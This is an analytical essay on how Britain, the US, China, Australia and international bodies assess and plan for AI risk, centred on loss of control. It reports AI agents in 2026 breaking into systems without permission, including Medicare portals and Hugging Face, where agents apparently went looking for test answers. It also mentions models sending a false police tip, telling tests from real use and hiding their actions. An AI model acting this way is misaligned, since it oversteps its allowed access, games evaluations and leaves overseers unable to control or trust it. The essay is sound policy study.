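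### AI in the National Risk Register

Officials classed AI as a chronic risk in the July 2026 register, as they had in the 2025 edition. They assess AI itself in a separate document, and the register covers it mainly through its effects on other dangers. The Cabinet Office gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can automate, speed up and put within reach of less skilled people. According to MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026), a government paper published the same day as the register says that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) has increased the speed and scale of attacks. The government intends to respond with a National Cyber Action Plan.

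Three of the new entries are cyber attacks. In one, attackers break into one or more shared data centres and take customers' data, which could take years to restore. In another, malware makes a water company lose control of its systems, and recovery takes several months. The third disrupts police systems and compromises investigations. Each has a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and a moderate impact, with up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, as Infosecurity Magazine reported.

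The moderate score for the attack on water looks low beside the score for an accidental water failure. In the same edition, the Cabinet Office raised the impact of that failure to catastrophic, after finding that essential services would suffer much more than it had expected. Officials presumably assumed that an attacker would reach only one company. If AI let someone attack several companies at once, the harm could be closer to that of the accident.

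People could carry out any of these attacks without AI, so the entries assess what attackers might do, with AI as one reason the danger is growing. The additions that the Cabinet Office describes in its guide do not include a scenario in which an AI system itself escapes control, although a member of Parliament had asked in February about including one.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The fullest public British assessment of AI is a four-page entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis, which the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science produced in 2025. Officials reviewed the literature, had experts challenge their work, and used workshops and existing scenarios to explore possible futures. They then mapped how chronic risks affect one another and how they affect acute risks. They gave no likelihood scores because they considered traditional probabilistic assessment less suited to systemic,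 lasting risks.

The AI entry covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks and job losses, which could also reduce tax revenue. The map links AI to two acute risks, cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the second because someone might use AI to design a bioweapon. The longer-term uncertainties are how many jobs AI will displace and whether an arms race will make it harder for countries to agree on controlling misuse. Officials mention that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but they don't describe a system acting outside human control.

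The entry names no lead department for AI. It lists examples of measures against the risk, such as the work of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. But officials caution that the examples in the analysis may not represent current policy.

They also call the analysis a snapshot and plan a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. That is a long gap for AI. According to the analysis, the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months. Doubling every four months would increase it about 4,000-fold in four years (2^12). The doubling time comes from a 2023 review and such growth is unlikely to last, but even doubling once a year would mean a 16-fold increase over the same period.

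### What follows from calling AI chronic

A chronic risk gets no worst-case scenario or score, so it doesn't feed into the planning assumptions for emergencies. AI isn't on the matrix or the Cabinet Office's list of the most significant risks. Nobody has to publish an estimate of how many people an AI disaster could harm, or what the country would need to respond.

This matters less when the acute effects of a chronic risk have entries of their own. Climate change is also a chronic risk, but the register includes floods and heatwaves, which have owners and plans. The rule that departments must show how chronic risks worsen acute ones should also work reasonably well for cyber attacks and bioweapons. It doesn't work for loss of control, because the government has published no acute entry for an owner to update.

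Even when AI worsens an existing risk, the register may not show it. Suppose better AI tools doubled the two-year chance of each of the three new cyber attacks from 10 to 20 percent. The expected loss would double, but all three attacks would stay in the 5–25 percent band, so their dots would not move. If the attacks were independent, the chance of at least one in two years would rise from 27 to 49 percent. They might not be independent, since the same AI tool could help with all of them.

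There are good reasons to treat AI partly as a chronic risk. Job losses and the slow spread of disinformation don't fit a scenario with a start date and an emergency response. Nobody has a reliable probability for loss of control either, and RAND's 2024 assessment gave no likelihood for an AI catastrophe. But uncertainty alone needn't keep a danger out of the register, since the Cabinet Office included digital resilience failure despite the very wide range for its likelihood. The classified assessment may also contain more than the register, which omits some highly sensitive subjects.

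A chronic risk can be near-term, but the Cabinet Office discussed AI under "longer term challenges" in its July 2026 progress report on resilience, mentioning jobs, social trust, deepfakes and cyber attacks. The heads of the intelligence agencies have since described a more immediate danger.

### Other assessments inside the British government

The British government does assess loss of control elsewhere. When the security minister, Jarvis, called AI a chronic risk, he also said that the science department keeps an AI risk register covering "the full spectrum" of risks to Britain, including loss-of-control scenarios. The department doesn't appear to have published the register, so outsiders can't tell how often officials update it, how they score the scenarios or whether anyone has to plan for them.

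It is also unclear who is responsible for that register now. By early August 2026 the government had moved AI policy from the technology department to the centre of government and set up a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, according to an events company's article in *10 Things at Number 10* (Matthews, 2026). The move could put AI under a more powerful part of government, but it could also interrupt the work, as a change of lead department did for space weather.

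The AI Security Institute has the strongest technical staff for this kind of work. It tests what models can do, sometimes before their release. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which combined results from about two years of testing. These tests measure capabilities, which are only one part of a risk. A model's score on a hacking test doesn't show how many people would use the model for an attack, or how well British hospitals would cope with one.

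In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked for the science department's assessment of whether risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the department, described the institute's role in making evaluation more rigorous but did not say whether the present modelling was adequate. In another answer, Narayan said that the government was preparing for emerging risks, including the possibility of very rapid progress. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*. Scenarios can help with such preparation, but they describe what might happen without establishing how likely it is.

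On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which comes closer to being a permanent assessor. The centre will use information from all sources to separate real dangers from "bluster", according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). McCallum said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

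El Balad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, an Arabic article based on Politico's reporting, describes the centre as the third of its kind at MI5, after units for terrorism and for threats from other states. It draws on the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. It is partly meant to stop departments from issuing conflicting assessments. The government, not the centre, will decide how to respond.

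The centre has a clear owner and an experienced organisation to copy, but it may cover less than its name suggests. MI5 mostly deals with people and governments that intend harm. An AI model that escapes control because of a mistake in its training is closer to a hazard than a threat, at least until it starts working against people. McCallum noted that humans have never faced an actor able to out-think them, so MI5 is aware of the problem. It is unclear whether the centre will assess it regularly, and MI5 has not said how often the centre will report.

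McCallum also said that MI5's specialists, who study what Britain's opponents might do over the next five years, now see those timescales shrinking because of AI. The Cabinet Office assesses hazards over a five-year period, which would be long enough to include such changes if AI had an entry.

In October 2026, McCallum and the heads of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, briefed the Cabinet on security threats, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, which cited The Times. McCallum reportedly told ministers that AI was the most important thing for them to think about. One minister compared the moment to the early stages of Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis, when there were warning signs but too little action. This second-hand account describes the briefing as part of a roughly annual review, not a response to an imminent danger. If so, ministers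 already hear about AI fairly regularly.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, went further in public on 5 December, saying that her agency was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks" from rogue actors who might use AI to develop weapons or attack infrastructure, according to Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026). She also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, "imminent", and wanted mechanisms to keep those systems from advancing beyond human control. The same week, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI was in danger of developing beyond human control. Both were concerned about the next few years, the period that the register covers.

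### The United States

In 2026 the American intelligence agencies gave AI its own section, about a page long, in their Annual Threat Assessment. AI was far more prominent than in the 2024 or 2025 assessments, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Most of the section is about competition. The agencies describe China as the most capable rival, say that China aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030, and explain why advanced chips matter.

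In one sentence, the agencies call it essential that humans keep control of the machines and of how AI is used. In another, they say that AI's uses in defence and intelligence carry risks from autonomy, which people need to reduce through careful engineering before deploying the systems widely. They don't describe how control might fail, how likely that is or what the warning signs would be, although their Cold War predecessors had lists of warning signs for a Soviet attack.

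The sections on cyber attacks and on weapons of mass destruction don't mention AI, though the AI section notes that AI could influence cyber operations and help with weapons design. At the Senate hearing on the day of publication, Gabbard also described extortionists who had used an AI tool against governments, health services and emergency services.

Defense One notes that intelligence leaders spoke about AI's use in election interference and propaganda in 2024, but that the 2026 report and hearing had no meaningful discussion of either. In the meantime, the administration and its party had dismantled several efforts against misinformation. European officials still regard AI-generated propaganda as a serious threat, so the omission probably reflects American politics more than a reduced danger.

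The agencies' focus on foreign threats also leaves out a domestic risk, because American companies build many of the world's most capable models. If one of those models escaped control, the danger would start in the United States, with no foreign opponent for the agencies to study.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the U.S. Commerce Department, tests American AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers and has published evaluations of Chinese ones. It looks for capabilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking or designing biological weapons.

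President Trump added to this testing on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It provides for developers to give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which get early access. The order also sets up classified benchmarking, in which officials measure models with secret tests. It states that the process is not a requirement for a permit.

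It is unclear how binding the order is. The National Law Review calls the access a "requirement" but describes the framework for choosing trusted partners as voluntary. It also reports that in June and July, for national security reasons based on an executive order, developers had to withdraw models they had released to a select few. If that is right, the process has more force than the word "voluntary" suggests. But the access is for "up to 30 days", so a developer might offer the government much less time.

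The order avoids the delays of a fixed calendar, because officials test a new model when it is ready instead of waiting for next year's report or for the next catastrophic risk assessment in 2033. But testing one model does not measure the danger to the country, which also depends on how many models are in use, who has them and how good the defences are. Classified results make it hard for outsiders to check the work. A later president could revoke the order as easily as Gabbard abolished the team behind Global Trends. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would require government evaluations of frontier models, but none is law.

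### China

China has gone further than Britain or the United States in naming AI as a possible source of emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces how officials have tried to put this into practice.

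In September 2025 a Chinese national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. They sort security incidents, such as AI-generated cyber attacks and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also recommend automated monitoring of models' inputs and outputs. The guidelines call for companies to prepare for incidents, watch for warning signs, respond, and review their response. These steps follow the four phases that Chinese law sets out for other emergencies, so officials can use a system they already know from floods and epidemics.

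The same committee listed loss of human control among the risks in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, and in the 2025 edition it made preventing that loss a principle of governance.

Zhang and colleagues infer from the emergency plan that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. AI's place on the plan's list is weak evidence for that, because it doesn't show how severe an incident officials have in mind. The governance framework is better evidence, since it refers explicitly to weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Zhang and colleagues also count an event as a catastrophe if it causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, a fairly low threshold that is far below the one for a global catastrophe under American law. They acknowledge that China's current rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security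 problems.

Since 2023, China has required providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Chinese officials can therefore stop a release, a power that the American order disclaims. But providers have to show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values", and a model could pass such a test and still be dangerous.

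China seems to have an emergency plan for AI, but it has published no standing national assessment of how likely the emergencies are or how much harm they could do. British officials assess AI in several places, but the public documents contain no emergency plan for losing control of it.

### Leaving the assessment to developers

The European Union and some American states make developers assess the risks of their own models. Under the EU's code of practice, companies consider four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological and similar weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They define levels of capability, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass the highest. They must also report incidents quickly, within two days if AI causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. The code is voluntary,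 but companies that don't sign it must show in other ways that they comply with the law.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. New York has passed a similar law. Both cover models that might evade their developer's control.

Developers know their models better than any ministry does, and these rules give regulators some of that knowledge. But a company that wants to release a model has a reason to judge it safe. The British system has a similar problem, because departments score the risks they are responsible for. Each company also assesses only its own models, so a government that collected every company's assessment would still have to work out the combined danger from all the models.

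### International assessments

The main recurring assessment of AI is international. After the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* from independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers for the first full edition, published in January 2025. Bengio's team published two shorter updates that autumn because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

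The experts review published research on what AI can do, what harm it could cause and how well the safeguards work. They cover misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and treat loss of control as a kind of malfunction. In the 2026 edition, they concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could allow a dangerous capability to go unnoticed. The models have changed in the ten months since, so the conclusion that they lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control needs rechecking.

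This report is published regularly, uses a consistent approach, and covers loss of control directly. Its weakness is that nobody has to act on it. It contains no policy recommendations, and no government has to compare the findings with its own emergency plans.

A second international series began in November 2026 with *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a group of contributors for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation that aims to publish a new edition every year. The group judged that misuse, false information and failures of critical systems were the most pressing problems and had already done real harm. They thought nobody yet understood well enough what would trigger a catastrophe, and saw this as a reason to assess such risks in advance. The report does not cover military AI.

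The group also used 22 indicators to examine how well 24 countries had prepared. Most did relatively well on institutions but worse on testing and on checking that companies comply. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven countries, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh relied on public information, so their results, like the health security index before Covid-19, may overrate institutions that exist mainly on paper. The results may also underrate work that governments keep secret.

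### Checking the arrangements against the five features

The table compares the main arrangements with the features of a full standing assessment.

| Arrangement | Cycle | Owner | Method | Main readers | Link to plans or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic Risks Analysis | Next edition by 2029 | Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science | Published, without likelihood scores | Policymakers, planners and businesses | Owners of acute risks must take account of it |
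| British AI risk register | Not public | Science department, as of February 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| MI5's AI centre | Not public | MI5 | Intelligence from all sources | Government | Government decides the response |
| ATA | Yearly, by law | ODNI | Joint judgement of the agencies | Congress | None required |
| US executive order | Before a model's release | Federal government | Classified tests | Federal officials | Affects who gets early access |
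| Chinese emergency plan and guidelines | No public assessment cycle | National authorities | Four levels of incident | Officials and AI companies | Part of the national emergency system |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Yearly so far | Independent experts | Review of research | Participating governments | None |

No arrangement clearly has all five features. The gaps are widest for loss of control over AI, which appears mostly in a register that the public can't read, in non-binding Chinese guidance, and in an international report that no government has to act on. American and British intelligence agencies have more regular access to people in power, but they write mainly about rivals, criminals and terrorists. This fits the idea that governments give steadier attention to enemies. It may also have a simpler cause, since attackers are already using AI and the agencies already had staff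 watching them.

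## Whether existing habits work for AI

Officials who regularly assess dangers rely on six things: an estimate of likelihood, a worst-case scenario, an enemy whose intent they can judge, someone responsible for the danger, a way of observing it, and lessons from past events. These habits carry over fairly well to people who misuse AI, such as criminals who use a model to write malware, because governments have long experience of watching criminals. The habits are harder to apply to loss of control, because an AI system may do harm that nobody asked for and the best evidence may be on its developer's computers.

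| Part of an assessment | Misuse by people | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Rough, with recent attacks as a guide | Mostly expert opinion |
| Worst-case scenario | Existing scenarios for cyber and biological attacks | Few official ones, and no obvious upper limit |
| Enemy with intent | Criminals, terrorists and hostile states | A model's goal, which is hard to discover |
| Owner | Security agencies | Often unclear |
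| Observation | Intelligence and victims' reports | Mainly developers' own records |
| Past events | Many attacks | Near misses, but no disaster |

### Enemies who use AI

Security agencies can treat AI as making familiar enemies more capable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with 80 nationally significant cyber attacks in the year to August 2026. It expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or another hostile state, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Australia's cyber agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, an 80 percent rise, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to exploit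 stolen passwords. In all these cases, officials can study the attackers and compare new attacks with old ones.

Officials could borrow part of the method to assess AI models that act against their developers' wishes, although such models aren't enemies in this sense. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, says three conditions together could make people lose control of an AI system: it has a goal its developers didn't intend, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. These conditions resemble the intent, capability and vulnerability that British officials consider when they assess an attack.

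The goal is the hardest of the three to judge. The UN panel warns that current training can lead AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. A developer may also replace a model within months, so a judgement about its goals goes out of date much faster than one about a foreign government's.

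### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, estimated the likelihood of AI catastrophes with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

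The researchers divided AI risks into 24 categories. Each expert rated only the ones they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each category. For each one, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies continued their existing practices, then assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks.

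| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with existing practices | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment (AI pursuing unintended goals) | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

With existing practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With the extra measures, all 24 still had at least a 5 percent chance.

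The figures cover disasters that cause either 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so they are not estimates of the chance of a million deaths. Treating the two thresholds as equivalent values each death at $100,000. In the British register, the top category starts at about 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds, which implies at least £10 million per death. Much of the probability in the study may therefore come from expensive disasters that kill few people. News reports can easily leave out the financial threshold, as Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) does when it opens with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions.

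Adding the risks from each category does not give the total risk. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent, but it would be only 10 percent if the catastrophes always happened together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined estimate, and they think catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in either of the top two categories.

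The experts may also be too worried. Some nominated themselves for the study, and people who specialise in a danger tend to take it more seriously than others do. Forecasters in two earlier studies put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, though one study set the threshold at 800 million deaths. The researchers describe their own results as a summary of expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. The experts disagreed most about dangers with no past cases, including misalignment.

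Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, summarised the study online, and a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how different the probabilities would be if they covered all causes instead of just AI. Grilo suggested that if they would barely change, people may be associating AI with risks that already existed. A government deciding what to spend on AI safety needs to know how much risk AI adds.

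An Australian exercise shows how uncertain such figures are. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes how researchers applied the British register's method to AI in Australia, with 64 experts. These experts gave loss of control a 10 to 20 percent chance of killing more than nine people or costing more than $20 million within five years. The Delphi experts gave misalignment about the same chance of causing a catastrophe, although their threshold for deaths was more than 100,000 times higher. The two groups defined the danger differently, and the first considered only Australia while the second considered the whole world, but such similar answers are still a reason for caution about the figures.

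These estimates are good enough to decide whether AI belongs in a register. A 5 percent chance over five years is about 1 percent a year, which is 1,000 times the minimum British officials once required. Even the forecasters' lowest figure, 0.01 percent over about eight years, comes to 1 in 80,000 a year, just above that minimum. The estimates are much less useful for deciding whether to spend £10 million or £10 billion. The British likelihood scale wouldn't help, because it puts every figure in the table above in the same 5–25 percent band, with or without the extra measures.

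### Scenarios, owners and observation

A reasonable worst-case scenario excludes highly unlikely extremes, but nobody knows which extremes are highly unlikely for loss of control over AI. The scenario could therefore be anything from a leaked database to human extinction. Officials could reduce this problem by writing several scenarios, as the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended for pandemics.

A scenario can be useful even without an estimate of its probability. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials could ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it would consult, and whether it would have the legal power to make the cloud company shut the model down. If they couldn't answer, they would have found a gap in the government's preparations, however unlikely the scenario.

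It is often unclear which agency would take charge. The Strategist points out that Australia has regulators for AI in medical devices and aviation, but in 2025 it had none responsible for general-purpose AI. TechTarget argues that security threats get attention sooner partly because governments can more easily identify them and assign responsibility for them. A cyber agency would clearly handle an attack by hackers, but it is less clear that it would handle a model that manipulates its developer's staff.

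AI and asteroids perhaps differ most in who can observe them. Astronomers in several countries can check an asteroid's orbit for themselves, but a developer may be the only one who knows what its unreleased model has done. In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga lists some of the delays in discovering or confirming incidents in 2026. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Google took about four months to confirm a break-in by its Gemini model.

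Governments can measure capabilities more easily, because they can test a model themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Over the two years that the British register uses for attacks, doubling every eight months gives an 8-fold increase and doubling every five months a 28-fold one, so an assessment based on the older rate would be badly wrong well before its period ended.

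### The break-ins of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine entered, without permission, a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It also reached three other government systems. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government in mid-September, 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

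In July, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents. A co-founder of Mitiga counted about 30 such disclosures by the four companies between July and October, and thinks the true number of incidents was probably over 80. Mitiga sells security services, so its co-founder has a reason to stress the danger. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* cites a database in Vienna that lists 30 incidents since 2022. The counts differ partly because there is no agreed definition of an incident.

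The incidents were near misses, and people disagree about how close they came to disaster. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who was until recently head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He says the main differences are that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take full control (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Those are large differences, but a cyber defence might not have stopped agents that had such aims. The UN panel similarly warned that people eventually stopped this break-in, but that this does not show they can reliably control agents.

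The lack of a disaster so far offers little reassurance. Suppose there were 30 similar incidents, none of which led to a disaster. If each had the same independent chance p of doing so, the probability of seeing no disaster is (1 − p)^30. This is 5 percent when p is 9.5 percent, so the record can rule out, with reasonable confidence, only chances above 9.5 percent. With 80 incidents, the limit would be 3.7 percent. The true chance could be far lower, and it will change as models become more capable.

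The incidents provide evidence about the early steps of a loss of control. They show that agents can leave a test environment and enter other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. They reveal much less about later steps, such as whether an agent could survive a determined effort to shut it down. Analysts could estimate the steps separately, as with reactors, but they couldn't yet measure most of them.

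### How governments reacted

Australia reacted quickly to the Medicare incident. On 24 September its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review. The review would cover reporting rules, responsibilities within government, the obligations of AI companies, and whether penalties were strong enough. Although the AI agent involved had acted on its own, the review focused on preparing for cyber incidents.

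On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but the government did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of the recommendations. One is to consider requiring AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, to be reported by a deadline. Another is to explore protections for people who promptly report incidents and near misses. A third is to consider making it a criminal offence for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

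Albanese also promised an AI safety regulator that could test models independently and impose large penalties, as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents. Until that duty exists, companies can decide whether to tell the government about them.

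Britain's pledges were vaguer. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government was working with the NCSC and the AI Security Institute on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). The government was also considering stronger protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two pilot schemes had already used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems.

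Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She also warned that a reporting duty might apply only to victims, such as hospitals and water companies. That would be an important weakness, because victims may not know that anything has happened. The Indian Express' *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley* makes a similar point about the Australian and American break-ins, which the governments did not detect themselves.

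Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The Mitiga co-founder objected that the guidance overlooks the organisations the agents broke into, which were doing neither. The agencies also leave out actions that an attacker causes by feeding an agent hostile instructions, since they treat those actions as instructed behaviour. This separates loss of control from misuse in principle, but someone responding to an incident may not know at first which it is.

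The reaction went somewhat beyond cyber security. The American guidance is about agents acting without instructions, and Australia's planned regulator would look for serious risks of any kind. In December the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which people could tell when AI was going wrong and intervene. But none of the three governments has announced a regular public estimate of how likely loss of control is or how much harm it could do.

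Officials may have concentrated on cyber security because they already had agencies, laws and proposals for it. The British bill was before Parliament when Narayan spoke, so ministers could add to it. This fits Birkland's work on focusing events, in which what follows an event depends heavily on who has a proposal ready. Advocates of loss-of-control assessment had ideas but no bill or agency of comparable standing.

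### Planning without a forecast

Capability-based planning would let governments prepare for AI crises without first agreeing on how likely those crises are. Mengesha and colleagues designed a version that covers four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological disasters, and cyber disasters.

The scenarios for each kind of crisis vary along three dimensions with two options each, which gives eight combinations. For loss of control, the dimensions are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. This method is meant to produce a varied set of scenarios instead of a list of the ones people find most likely.

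The next step is to list the capabilities a government might need, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. Raters ask whether the capability is relevant to a scenario, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects. Finally, officials choose a rule for setting priorities, such as a "no-regret" rule, which favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, or an insurance rule, which is based only on the worst scenarios.

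The pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities. The researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings per capability, and thought 12 of the 13 would generally need advance preparation. Getting institutions to act and organising joint international action came near the top under most of the ranking rules.

Loss of control was especially demanding, with some scenarios requiring 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had an independent 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all would work is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent. The researchers thought existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis but were less well suited to loss of control. This fits the difference between misuse and loss of control described above, but it is weak evidence because the same small team chose the scenarios and made the judgements. The team doesn't put much weight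 on the rankings.

The method also can't entirely avoid judging likelihood. If a quarter of the scenarios concern loss of control, that danger gets a quarter of the weight, however likely it is. The results don't show how much of each capability to buy, when to buy it, or what a particular government already has. A full version with several raters would need thousands of judgements.

Two of the researchers' suggestions would require few resources: choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking that officials have working contacts with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. Britain could also add AI scenarios to its National Capabilities Assessment.

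### Response plans and a weekly council

Proposals for AI emergency plans predate the break-ins. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagined a company that used AI to speed up its own research until nobody could control the process. They wanted the American government to interview developers' staff regularly, place inspectors inside AI companies, and create a unit to forecast capabilities and alert national security advisers. They also wanted regular drills and plans with agreed triggers. The voluntary practices of October 2026 partly overlap with these proposals, but they don't establish who in government could order a shutdown.

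A plan for loss of control could easily become one of Clarke's fantasy documents. The developer or its computers might be in another country, and agents might find ways around safeguards they understand. Shutting down a widely used model could also disrupt businesses and public services that depend on it, so officials would hesitate to act on uncertain evidence. These are good reasons to rehearse a plan before relying on it. In an exercise, officials might discover, for example, that no minister has the power to cut off a model's computing supply.

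A government could also copy the Cold War's Watch Committee by having a council of senior officials meet weekly about AI. Its staff would look for agreed warning signs, such as AI agents that disable their monitoring or copy themselves to other computers. The council would then send ministers a short judgement that records any disagreements. Weekly meetings would suit a danger that can change within months, and would get officials used to working together before a crisis.

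Most of the council's meetings would produce nothing new, and it might grow complacent or raise too many false alarms. Reports that every agency must approve can also become bland, as the Watch Committee's did. In Britain the council could duplicate the work of MI5's new centre, unless one reported to the other. According to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a sceptical blog post, President Trump has announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence. It is unclear whether the force will make regular assessments.

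A council would also need information from companies. A weekly council could have met 12 times between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's message to the Australian government without hearing about the break-in. A duty to report incidents quickly should therefore come first, with some protection for developers who report near misses.

### The sceptics' case

AI Central argues that the incidents of 2026 were minor but drew a major reaction. A spam filter caught the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the agents that made unauthorised edits on Wikimedia's websites changed no public content. The post compares press coverage of AI incidents to coverage of plane crashes, since in both cases reporters rarely mention the enormous number of times nothing goes wrong. It also suggests that AI companies benefit from warnings about their own products.

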